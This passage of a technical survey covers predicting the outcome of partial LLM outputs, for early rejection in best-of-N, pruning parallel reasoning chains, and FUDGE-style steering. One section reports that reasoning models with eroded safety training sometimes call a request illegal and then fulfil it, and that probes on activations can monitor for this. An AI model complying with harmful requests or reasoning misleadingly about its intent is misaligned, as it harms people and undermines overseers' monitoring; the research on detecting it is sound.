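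They first checked whether partial scores were informative by scoring 1,000 responses to one prompt after 256 tokens and again at the end. Dropping every response whose partial score was below that of the response with the highest final score would have kept that best response and saved about 85.5% of the tokens. That threshold is only known in hindsight, so the actual method drops a fixed fraction of responses.

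Speculative rejection on a single processor reached rewards that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match. Part of that advantage may come from software, because best-of-N ran on a standard library function and speculative rejection on a purpose-built system. Because the same reward model both chose and scored the answers, Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare each method's answers with those from best-of-120. Speculative rejection won 66% of these comparisons on average and best-of-3,840 won 63%, so the answers with higher rewards were also better by a second measure.

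Sun and colleagues used reward models that had learned to score finished answers, so the scores for partial answers did not estimate the prefix value. They propose training the models to predict the expected final score instead. Maystre and colleagues tried a simple version of this on GSM8K. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B write 32 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. They then trained another copy of the model as a verifier, using the temporal-consistency loss.

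Because of this pairing, the verifier had to learn from the solutions rather than the difficulty of the problems. After eight tokens, its ROC AUC was almost 0.7, clearly better than that of a verifier trained with direct cross-entropy.

In "boosted best-of-N", the model writes the first 10 tokens of 2N solutions, the verifier keeps the best N, the model finishes them, and the verifier picks a winner. This took 23% to 33% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-N to reach the same accuracy. If solutions are about 150 tokens long, finishing eight selected openings gave the same accuracy as finishing roughly 11 to 13 unselected ones. Perfect selection would have matched at least 16, so selecting on the first 10 tokens achieved a good part of the possible gain.

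It is less clear how much of this would carry over to stronger models. Current models solve nearly all grade-school problems at the first attempt, which leaves few wrong answers to drop. On harder problems, the first ten tokens may be a stock phrase that every answer shares. The token count also omits the verifier's computation. This matters little in a comparison with ordinary best-of-N, which needs a verifier too, but it makes the method look more efficient than it is compared with majority voting, which uses no verifier and returns the most common final answer.

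*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) applied the idea to beam search, in which a system extends several candidate solutions side by side and repeatedly keeps the best. Rejecting candidates after 32 to 64 tokens cut later computation by 60% to 85%, with little risk of losing the best one. Accuracy improved less when the candidates were similar or when the system kept many of them anyway.

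### Long chains of reasoning

A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens or more before it answers, so dropping an unpromising attempt early can save much more computation. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) started 64 answers to each problem, paused them at 2,048 tokens and finished only eight. Their predictor, STOP, adds a few special tokens to the end of a paused answer. A small trained adapter processes these tokens using the base model's stored calculations, and an output layer turns the result into a score. Each check took 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a separate judge that had to reread the text.

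The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Choosing eight at random would match the first column on average.

| Model (parameters) | All 64 answers | Eight kept by STOP | Eight kept by a separate judge | Eight kept by the model's own confidence | Tokens per problem, all 64 | Tokens per problem, STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
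| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 22.8 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 23.8 | 785,000 | 207,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 39.7 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 41.7 | 703,000 | 198,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion | 70.7 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 70.4 | 1,427,000 | 291,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 20 billion | 71.0 | 75.4 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 673,000 | 191,000 |

STOP did best in all 20 combinations of model and test in the paper, although most of its gains on mathematics were only a few points. The other two methods sometimes did worse than choosing at random. Most of the saving in tokens comes from finishing eight answers instead of 64, which any rule for choosing them would achieve, so the predictor's contribution is the higher accuracy.

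For the smallest model, more than half of the remaining tokens were in the 56 discarded openings, each 2,048 tokens long. Keeping four answers instead of eight would reduce the total by only about another fifth. Discarding answers earlier would save more tokens but give the predictor less text to use.

These percentages are averages over the answers kept. A real system has to return one answer, which Bi and colleagues choose by majority vote. They report that with the same amount of computation, pruning raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on this test from 84% to nearly 90%, a difference of about two problems. In a separate competition with 50 problems and a fixed time limit, their system scored 42 and 43 with pruning and 39 without. Scores were higher with pruning on both tests, but both tests are small.

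They also compared rollout labels with single verdicts as training targets, a comparison missing from the work on safety detectors. With 32 continuations per prefix, 36.7% of the kept answers to the 2024 AIME were correct, against 35.4% with one. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, 41.7% were correct with 32 continuations and 40.8% with one. Averaging over rollouts therefore raised accuracy by about one percentage point but took 32 times as much computation per label. Using the same computation to label more prefixes might have helped as much.

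The best share of answers to keep fell as the cut-off came later or the token budget grew. Bi and colleagues fitted a formula to this pattern. For answers of about 8,650 tokens, a cut-off at 2,048 and a budget of 158,000 tokens, the formula gives a share of about 10%. For answers of about 12,000 tokens, a cut-off at 3,000 and a budget of 275,000, it gives about 30%. The general pattern is plausible, but the formula is based on only one small model and two tests, which isn't enough to separate the effect of answer length from other differences between the tests.

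Wrong answers can also take more tokens to finish than correct ones. On one AIME problem in *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), incorrect attempts averaged 42,500 tokens and correct ones 35,300. That paper scores the model's activations at the end of each reasoning step, so the system can drop an answer at many points instead of one. Duplicate answers also waste computation. *DeepPrune* (2025) found that about 80% of parallel attempts gave identical final answers, and used a judge to end those that looked redundant. The judge's ROC AUC was 0.71 when given the first 800 tokens. Dropping duplicates is riskier if the system relies on a majority vote, because the number of attempts that agree is evidence of correctness.

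### Good reasoning or an easy problem?

To choose which answers to drop, a predictor has to distinguish good from bad answers to the same question. Many studies of partial reasoning instead test whether a predictor can separate correct from incorrect answers across different questions, where the difficulty of each question already predicts much of the result.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained a small neural network on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to predict whether a chain of reasoning would end correctly. They used three mathematics datasets and balanced each so that half the answers were correct. Before the model had written any tokens, the predictor was right 60% to 76.4% of the time. The highest accuracy was for Llama on olympiad problems, and it was almost the same (75.9%) after the whole solution.

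Afzal and colleagues suggest that models encode important information about the solution early. But if reading a complete solution doesn't improve the predictor's accuracy, its predictions probably depend on which problems Llama can solve rather than on how this attempt went. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, reading the complete solution did raise accuracy, from 60% to 69.4%.

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025), Qwen3-8B answered 750 easy and 750 hard problems from a mathematics dataset, once each. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with a ROC AUC of 0.84. A baseline that used only next-token uncertainty and length reached 0.59 at best. David concludes that the model assesses its own chance of success within a few tokens.

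The baseline does not take the question into account. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's group would have a ROC AUC of 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, but problems within each group still differ in difficulty. Answers were also limited to 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit, so the probe may partly have been predicting which problems would take too long.

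As *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out, a study with one answer per question contains no pairs from the same question, so question difficulty alone could produce any ROC AUC it reports. Collecting several answers per question doesn't solve this if the study pools them all. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a score based on the model's certainty about each token had a pooled ROC AUC of 0.799, but only 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, where the ROC AUC was 0.801, so the same-question result had almost no effect on the pooled figure.

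A predictor that mostly measures how hard a question is could help a system decide how many answers to start, but not which of them to drop. This helps explain why a linear probe can perform well in one study and add little in another. When Bi and colleagues replaced their adapter with a linear classifier, 31.7% of the kept answers to the 2024 AIME were correct, barely above the 30.1% for all 64.

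### Whether activations add anything to the text

Afzal and colleagues compared their predictor with BERT, an older and much smaller language model that was given only the text. Before generation, BERT's accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 69.1%, lower than the activation-based predictor's on every dataset. But the activations came from a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so that model's greater ability to interpret text could explain the gap as easily as information found only in its activations.

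*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) took 237 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and cut off every answer before it stated a result. A probe on the activations picked the correct answer in 71% of pairs. A simple text classifier based on word frequencies picked it in 76%, using the same 48 tokens.

The probe also seems to have relied on timing. It was right 76% of the time in the 185 pairs where the incorrect answer stated its result first, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, in the other 52 pairs. It may therefore have rated an answer as more likely to be wrong when there were signs that the answer was about to finish. That cue could help decide which answers to drop, but it would fail with a model whose hasty answers are usually right.

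Other tests found a small advantage for activations. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) predicted which chains of reasoning would fail to settle on an answer. Across nine prefix lengths, probes on activations had an average ROC AUC 0.035 higher than a baseline built from visible behaviour. The probes' AUCs were only 0.56 to 0.62, and the difference could be due to chance.

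The probe's design can matter more than access to activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicted which option DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose on multiple-choice questions. A linear probe that read one token's activations was right 32% of the time, while one that combined information from many tokens was right 88% of the time. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried a similar test on a much smaller model and could not reproduce the early prediction. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, the probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. The paper sets this result aside because one of its planned controls failed. The result still suggests checking whether a probe predicts the final choice or only detects the next option to be mentioned, since the two are easy to confuse.

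None of this shows that activations contain information about the outcome that an equally capable reader could not get from the text. The main reason to use activations is still that reading them takes little compute.

### Predicting whether the reply will be safe

The same methods can predict whether a reasoning model will comply with a harmful request. Chan and colleagues studied open models whose safety training had become less effective after further training on mathematics and science. They cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence, had the model reply from that point, and classified the reply with a benchmark's classifier.

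On a test of 60 cases, the linear probe, trained on only 100 examples, did better than seven graduate students and GPT-4.1, even when GPT-4.1 had the same 100 examples in its prompt. The students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as length. The reasoning was often misleading, since a model might call a request illegal and then fulfil it.

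Predicting far ahead was harder. The probe's F1 for a reply 50 sentences later was 35 to 40 with at most five sentences of reasoning, and 50 to 60 with 30 to 40 sentences. Probes trained on complete reasoning did better at this task than probes trained to look ahead. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the outcome is often settled early.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found much stronger early signals in four other models. A linear probe on the activations at the first token of reasoning predicted refusal or compliance with a ROC AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. A text classifier that read the same token was close to chance, so they conclude that the signal is in the activations rather than the words. But the activations also reflect the whole prompt, which the text classifier should have been given for a fair comparison. Because each prompt had only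 one response, the probe may also have learned which requests a model usually refuses, and nothing about a particular attempt.

Ri and colleagues sampled several replies from the same partial reasoning and found that the replies mostly agreed once 20% of the reasoning was in place. Turning the reasoning off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. A system that generates several drafts to find a safe one would gain little on those prompts, because nearly all the drafts would end the same way. It would gain most on requests where the outcome varies, and a predictor's average performance over all prompts is a poor guide to how well it does on those requests.

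Training can also make the outcome easier to predict. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sampled continuations from partial reasoning and labelled them safe or unsafe. After further training meant to make the model's reasoning more informative, two text monitors and a linear probe all predicted those labels better on three safety benchmarks.

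## Steering generation with a prefix predictor

Choosing among drafts only works if the base model writes a good one often enough. Steering instead changes the next-token probabilities to make the model more likely to write a text with the desired attribute. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation), applies the rule directly.

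### From Bayes' rule to whole texts

Suppose the prefix x₁…xᵢ₋₁ exists, and a program has to sample the next token as if the finished text were certain to have the attribute. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate token xᵢ is

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, attribute) = P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × V(x₁…xᵢ) / V(x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

The first factor is the base model's own probability for the token. The fraction is the prefix value after the token divided by the value before it. The value before is the same for every candidate, so the program doesn't need to know it. It multiplies each base probability by the value after that token, then rescales the products to sum to one. Here is one step with three candidates:

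| Candidate | Base probability | Value after the token | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The products add up to 0.35, which equals the value before the step because of temporal consistency. C becomes the most likely token, but A still has a probability of 0.29 because 29% of texts with the attribute continue with A.

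The probability of a whole steered text is the product of its steps. Each prefix value appears in the numerator at one step and in the denominator at the next, so everything cancels except the last value and the first:

P(x₁…xₙ) × V(x₁…xₙ) / V(prompt)

The value of a finished text is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Steering therefore gives texts without the attribute probability 0 and divides the base probability of every other text by the overall probability of the attribute. The resulting distribution is, by definition, P(text | attribute).

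The toy model confirms this. Steered towards "contains a c", it writes "abcab" with probability

65/211 × 19/65 × 9/19 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/211

That is correct, since 211 equally likely strings contain a c.

Exact steering therefore leaves the relative probabilities of texts with the attribute unchanged. Sampling complete texts until the judge accepts one gives the same distribution, but it takes about a thousand attempts if only one text in a thousand has the attribute. Steering generates only one text, but it needs accurate values at every step. With a trained predictor, the factors no longer cancel exactly, and the implied conditional model can differ more from the true one as the text gets longer.

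### FUDGE's three experiments

Yang and Klein had GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) write second lines for the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. They checked the lines automatically, using a pronouncing dictionary. A line passed if it had ten syllables in the right stress pattern, rhymed perfectly with the first line, and ended with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Many of Shakespeare's own lines failed because they contain words missing from the dictionary, drop a syllable, or use loose rhymes such as "one" and "alone".

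The training data were 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Medium. Yang and Klein took random stretches of 10 to 30 syllables and cut up to ten syllables off the end. Three small neural networks each learned to predict one property of the full stretch from the shortened text: whether it would be in iambic metre, whether it would end in a given rhyme sound, or whether it would end a sentence. The rhyme and sentence networks also received the number of syllables still to come. Although the data contained almost no correct couplets, the networks could learn each property separately.

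With FUDGE, 44% of the lines passed, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM, an older steering method. In one example, FUDGE followed "And even thence thou wilt be stol'n, I fear" with "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Placing "clear" two syllables earlier would also have rhymed, but the line would have been too short. The predictors made "pretty" a good choice because it left room for "clear" as the tenth syllable.

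If the predictors had been exact, every line would have passed, so the 44% pass rate also reflects their errors. Yang and Klein point out that a system like *Hafez* could pass every time by forbidding any word that breaks the metre or rhyme. FUDGE is more useful for attributes such as topic or formality, which no such word-by-word rule can guarantee.

For topic control, GPT-2 Medium wrote 420 passages of 80 tokens on seven topics, including space, politics and religion. Each topic had a list of words, and the predictor estimated whether each word would appear in the rest of the passage. Counting those words would have rewarded repetition, so Yang and Klein counted related words from a second list that the program never used. They also had three crowdworkers compare each FUDGE passage with one from each of the other methods. The last two columns show the share of passages the workers judged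 on topic.

| Method | Correct couplets | Related topic words per passage | On topic, this method | On topic, FUDGE in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 0% | 0.22 | 16% | 78% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 21% | 0.28 | 24% | 76% |
| Fixed bonus for listed words | – | 0.14 | 49% | 75% |
| PPLM | 0% | 0.48 | 45% | 74% |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.59 | – | – |

The fixed bonus often made the model repeat the listed words, and workers rated the resulting passages 2.50 out of 5 for fluency. FUDGE scored 4.16 and PPLM scored 4.05. One FUDGE passage about space described a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" was not on the list, but it was useful because it led to "Earth", which was.

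This experiment follows Bayes' rule only loosely. The predictor considers only words still to come, so the event it predicts changes at every step and the values from successive steps don't cancel. The program also averages log-probabilities over the listed words, with a weight chosen on a separate topic. The ratings are good evidence that looking ahead helps, but they don't show whether FUDGE samples from the right conditional distribution.

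The translation experiment aimed to turn informal Spanish conversations into formal English. Yang and Klein evaluated the results without human ratings, using BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference translations, and a separate classifier's average probability that the output was formal.

| Method | BLEU | BLEU, translator fine-tuned on conversations | Formality | Formality, fine-tuned translator |
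|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator alone | 16.98 | 22.03 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Translator, then a style-transfer model | 7.87 | 9.63 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 22.18 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Rewriting the finished translation made it almost perfectly formal but lost much of the meaning. FUDGE kept the meaning but raised formality only slightly, often just by correcting capitalization and punctuation. One possible reason is that its predictor learned from English sentences about entertainment and music rather than from the translator's own output, so its scores were not estimates of the translator's prefix values.

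### Where practice departs from Bayes' rule

Exact steering requires scoring every token in the vocabulary. FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens that are most likely under the base model. In the topic experiment, scoring only 100 tokens lowered the count of related words from 0.59 to 0.54, and scoring 400 raised it only to 0.61.

The limit could matter more for rare attributes. Suppose the excluded tokens have a total base probability of 2%, and each of them guarantees the attribute. They account for 4% of the true conditional distribution if the prefix value is 0.5, but two thirds of it if the prefix value is 0.03. The couplet and topic experiments narrowed the choice further with top-k sampling, which picked only among the 10 most likely tokens.

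Developers often want stronger steering, which they can get by raising each value to a power β. With β = 2, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.11, 0.15 and 0.73. The products now add up to 0.175, but the square of the previous value, 0.35, is about 0.12, so the numerators and denominators no longer cancel.

The effect occurs even when the predictor's values are perfect. Among toy strings that contain a c, 38% begin with one. Steering with β = 2 raises that share to 44%, although every string would contain a c without the extra strength. The extra strength favours texts whose openings make the attribute likely early over texts that acquire it late.

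Yang and Klein therefore avoided raising the strength in the couplet and translation experiments. Raising it can still be worthwhile when the predictor is imperfect and many steered texts lack the attribute. The topic experiment had a similar setting, roughly the number of listed words that should appear. Raising this setting from 4 to 8 increased the count of related words from 0.59 to 0.76. It also increased perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5, meaning a separate language model gave the text a lower probability.

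### Combining attributes

To steer towards two attributes at once, FUDGE multiplies the values from their predictors, or equivalently adds the logarithms. This lets a developer combine predictors without training a new one for each combination. FUDGE combined the metre, rhyme and sentence predictors this way. Multiplying is correct if the attributes are independent given the prefix.

Multiplying the predicted probabilities of two attributes can badly misdirect generation when the attributes are not independent given the prefix. Suppose that after token A, half the completions are formal and the other half are brief, so none are both. After token B, 30% are both formal and brief, and the rest are neither. The products are 0.25 for A and 0.09 for B. If the base model considers the tokens equally likely, steering favours A by almost three to one, though only B can lead to a text with both attributes.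 The correct calculation multiplies the probability of one attribute by the probability of the other *given* the first, which requires a predictor for the second attribute that takes the first into account.

Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, tested how much such dependence matters. They steered GPT-2 to write news articles in which each sentence had an assigned role, such as "main event" or "evaluation". When the predictor considered only the current sentence's role, annotators judged that 44% of sentences fitted their roles. Considering earlier roles too raised this to 64%, and adding later roles raised it to 67%. All three figures are rounded multiples of 1/45, which suggests that annotators judged 45 sentences per method. If so, adding later roles improved the result by only one sentence, which is weaker evidence of a benefit than the gain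 from earlier roles.

Spangher and colleagues' predictor was fairly weak, with an F1 of about 0.6. They suggest that it could still steer generation because it gave useful relative differences between candidates. That fits the mathematics, since steering depends only on the ratios between the candidates' values.

Multiplying separate predictors can work well despite the independence assumption. In *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, Zhang, Glass and He (2022) used FUDGE to steer a small GPT-2 model towards both a topic and a length range. FUDGE got both right in 88% of news texts, compared with 57% for a GPT-2 fine-tuned to take the attributes as input. For reviews with a chosen sentiment and length, the figures were 56% for FUDGE and 59% for the fine-tuned model. Replacing FUDGE's five-class classifiers with a separate yes-or-no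 classifier for each class raised its figure to 81%, so the lower score came largely from the predictors.

### PPLM, GeDi and Controlled Decoding

Three other methods share the same general aim but change the model's output differently. They are mainly of historical interest now, though their ideas recur in newer work.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced PPLM, which changes the base model's activations instead of multiplying its output probabilities. A language model stores calculations for earlier tokens and uses them to predict later ones. PPLM adds a change ΔH to those stored numbers, H, and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most increases the attribute's predicted probability:

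ΔH ← ΔH + αg / ‖g‖^γ

Here g is the gradient of log P(attribute | H + ΔH), α sets the step size, and γ controls how much the program normalizes the gradient. After 3 to 10 updates, the model computes new next-token probabilities from H + ΔH. The attribute model can be small, with about a thousand trainable parameters, or just a list of words.

Without a constraint, this process soon produces activations that score highly but lead to unnatural text. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalize the KL divergence between the altered and original next-token distributions. They also sample each token with probability proportional to (altered probability)^w × (original probability)^(1−w), with w usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

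PPLM needs access to the model's internals and several forward and backward passes per token. In Yang and Klein's topic experiment, it took a few hours to generate the text that FUDGE generated in 15 minutes. PPLM's complete failure on couplets is weaker evidence against changing activations, because its metre and rhyme predictors used only GPT-2's last hidden layer and were very inaccurate. Spangher and colleagues compared the two mechanisms more fairly, using the same kind of predictor for both. With full information about the sentence roles, 56% of sentences fitted their roles when they changed activations and 67% when they multiplied probabilities. Annotators rated the grammar 3.5 out of 5 for changing activations and 4.7 for multiplying probabilities.

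*GeDi* also multiplies probabilities, but takes them from its generative classifier. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes how GeDi uses these probabilities to both reweight and filter the base model's tokens. Filtering is another departure from Bayes' rule, because a removed token could still have led to some texts with the attribute. A related method, DExperts, compares the next-token probabilities of two fine-tuned models, an "expert" and an "anti-expert". It promotes tokens that are more likely under the expert and suppresses those that are more likely under the anti-expert.

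Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no attribute with a numerical reward for the finished text, such as its length or a score for helpfulness. V is then the expected reward if the base model writes the rest. At each step, the method chooses the next-token distribution π that maximizes

λ × (expected V after the next token) − KL(π ‖ base model)

The first term favours high rewards, and the second penalizes departures from the base model. The best distribution is proportional to the base probability times e^(λV). The objective is a constant minus the KL divergence between π and that distribution, so it is highest when the two are equal.

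With the earlier candidates and a reward of 1 for texts with the attribute, Controlled Decoding gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.28 and 0.30 at λ = 1, and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 at λ = 5. No λ reproduces FUDGE's 0.29, 0.26 and 0.46, because FUDGE uses the ratios between values and Controlled Decoding uses the differences. Controlled Decoding also never rules out a token, since a value of 0 multiplies the token's base probability by 1.

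Averaging rewards also ignores what later steering could achieve. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. The method treats them alike because their expected rewards are the same, even though later steps could steer towards the reward of 1 after the second token. Applying the same trade-off to whole texts, with λ = 5, would give the second token about six times as much extra weight as the first. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their step-by-step objective is more restrictive than one for whole texts.

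In these experiments, steering one token at a time did little for helpfulness and harmlessness. A blockwise version samples several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats. It did much better on helpfulness and harmlessness, though not as well as choosing among complete responses. For lengthening responses, six continuations per block did about as well as choosing among 50 complete responses. The blockwise version needs the predictor only to rank a few continuations, so it resembles early dropping more than Bayesian steering.

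Mudgal and colleagues trained the predictor on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and also used it with larger versions, where it performed about as well as choosing among complete responses. Prefix values depend on the base model, but the ranking of prefixes may carry over between related models. Mudgal and colleagues also combined two rewards without retraining. Adding a penalty for length kept responses from getting longer but reduced the gain in helpfulness and harmlessness.

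### Controlling language difficulty for learners

*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) used FUDGE to keep a chatbot for Japanese learners at a beginner's level. The base model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A much smaller model learned to predict a sentence's difficulty, on a five-level scale, from every prefix of that sentence.

Six university students each had one six-turn conversation with each of four versions of the chatbot, without knowing which was which. After every turn, they marked the words they didn't know and reported whether they understood the response as a whole.

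| Method | Responses understood | Words not understood | Naturalness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
| Easiest of five responses | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

The detailed prompt is a more relevant comparison than the one the paper emphasizes, a rise from 39.4% to 83.3%. It described the level, gave a sample dialogue, and listed 100 expressions the student knew. Students understood 30 of 36 responses with FUDGE and 21 of 36 with the detailed prompt. That is a large difference, but the data came from only six people, and one confusing turn can affect the next. The students also rated the detailed prompt slightly higher for comfort, at 8.00 against 6.83 for FUDGE.

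Unlike FUDGE, the prompted versions drifted towards harder language as the conversation went on. Jin and colleagues suspect that common response formats, such as lists of recommendations, trigger the drift. FUDGE has an advantage because it reapplies the difficulty score at every token, however long the conversation becomes.

For each of the 50 most likely tokens, the program added 80% of the predictor's logit to 20% of the base model's, which is far from the exact Bayes product. If one token is 100 times as likely as another under the base model, this mixture reduces the ratio to 100^0.2, or about 2.5, before the predictor's score has any effect. Jin and colleagues think the limit to 50 tokens helped keep the text fluent. When they raised the predictor's share above 90%, fluency fell sharply.

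Glandorf, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots*, applied similar steering to English grammar. They trained one predictor for each of 29 grammar skills and asked Llama 3.1 8B to use up to six of those skills in a single reply. McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, later re-evaluated the same replies. The table gives their results as the percentage of target constructions present and a language model's rating of how appropriate the replies were.

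| Method | One target | Six targets | Average | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70.6 | 42.0 | 53.8 | 4.45 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0 | 44.7 | 56.2 | 4.09 |
| FUDGE-style steering | 81.6 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 4.31 |
| Steering the fine-tuned model | 86.5 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 3.45 |

Steering helped most with several targets, and the replies remained almost as appropriate as before. Fine-tuning helped less and had the side effect of teaching the model to respond like the speakers in its training data. McCurdy and colleagues raised the average to 78.1% by steering 32 parallel drafts with a sampling method that corrects some of the errors of steering a single draft. They replaced trained predictors with short programs, most of them written by GPT-5.4, that check for signs of the target construction.

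*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) steers a reasoning model using the model's own representation of its future behaviour instead of a separate attribute model. It makes changes sentence by sentence rather than token by token.

### When prompting or fine-tuning does the job better

FUDGE's original experiments used models that could not reliably follow instructions. Newer models can, so a prompt is now the first thing to try. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) compared prompting with several steering methods on instruction-tuned models. Prompting was better at satisfying the constraints and produced more fluent text, but it was less effective on small base models such as GPT-2. Some structural constraints remained difficult, and a request for exactly two verbs could fail every time.

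The grammar experiments show the same dependence on the model's ability. McCurdy and colleagues tested nearly all of the 1,222 skills in a standard list for English learners. For beginner skills, GPT-5.4 with a prompt used the target construction 95.4% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the steered Llama 3.1 8B. For the most advanced skills, the figures were 95.8% and 74.6%. A developer who can use a model as capable as GPT-5.4 has little reason to steer a smaller one towards a grammar target. But steering can make a large difference for a model small enough to run on a phone. With a detailed prompt and eight parallel drafts, their method raised a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy on five grammar skills from 58% to 98%.

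Fine-tuning has an advantage when the base model rarely writes the desired kind of text, because steering can only reweight texts that the base model might write, and even a good predictor can't make up for their rarity. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, neither the base model nor the predictor had been trained on news about the requested topic. A fine-tuned model that took written commands produced the right topic 22% of the time, compared with 4% for a version of FUDGE that took the same commands. When they trained FUDGE's base model, but not its predictor, on texts about the missing topic, FUDGE's accuracy rose to 20%, which suggests that much of the failure came from the base model.

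The fine-tuned model also handled new combinations of attributes better. When the training data lacked a particular combination of sentiment and length, FUDGE's accuracy on reviews fell from 64% to 5%, while the fine-tuned model's fell only from 55% to 54%. However, this version of FUDGE used a single predictor for the whole command. Separate predictors for sentiment and length would not need training examples of that combination, so the result is evidence against joint predictors more than against steering.

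Fine-tuning is also more efficient when the attribute stays the same. Scoring 200 candidates at each step of a 500-token answer takes 100,000 predictions, while a fine-tuned model runs at its normal speed. Steering makes more sense when the attributes change often, or when each user needs a different setting, such as a personal vocabulary level. It requires the next-token probabilities of many candidates, so it can't be used with a model whose provider returns only text.

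## How prediction errors grow in steered text, and how to limit them

Steering is exact only if the prefix values are exact. A trained predictor's scores are approximate, and the program uses new ones at every token, so errors too small to notice in a test can greatly change a long text. Only some kinds of error grow with length, and several algorithms can limit that growth, mostly by using more computation.

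### The distribution that an imperfect predictor implies

Suppose a program steers with a predictor's score S instead of the true value V. The probability of the next token is then

Q(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) = P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × S(x₁…xᵢ) / Z(x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

P is the base model. Z is the sum of the products over all candidates, which is also the expected score after the next token. Multiplying the steps together gives the implied conditional model:

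Q(x₁…xₙ) = P(x₁…xₙ) × [S(x₁…xₙ) / Z(prompt)] × R₁R₂…Rₙ₋₁

Each Rᵢ = S(x₁…xᵢ) / Z(x₁…xᵢ) is a prefix's score divided by the expected score one token later. When the scores are true values, every Rᵢ equals 1 by temporal consistency, and the formula reduces to the exact one. With a trained predictor, these factors remain in the formula, one for every token except the last.

The KL divergence between Q and the true conditional distribution P* also splits into one term per token:

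KL(Q ‖ P*) = Σᵢ E[KL(Q(next token | prefix) ‖ P*(next token | prefix))]

The expectation is over the prefixes that the steered program writes. If the average divergence per token is constant, the total grows in proportion to length. Rohatgi and colleagues use this sum to show that if every score is within a factor κ of the true value, each token adds at most 2 log κ. For errors of up to 10%, the limit is 0.19 nats per token, or 190 nats for 1,000 tokens. A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

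Actual errors usually do much less damage, partly because rescaling cancels any error that all the candidates share.

### Why relative error matters

Steering multiplies each token's probability by its score, so the ratio between a score and the true value matters more than the difference. Suppose the base model gives two tokens a 50% probability each, and both have a true value of 0.0001. If the predictor scores one correctly but gives the other 0.001, the second token's weight is ten times too large, and its probability rises to 91% instead of staying at 50%.

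Squared error barely penalizes this mistake: the penalty is (0.001 − 0.0001)², or less than one millionth. Scoring 0.45 for a true value of 0.5 changes the token's weight by only 10%, but the penalty is about 3,000 times as large. Cross-entropy also penalizes this smaller relative error more, but only by a factor of about 7.5. This is another reason to prefer cross-entropy for a predictor that will be used for steering, especially towards a rare attribute.

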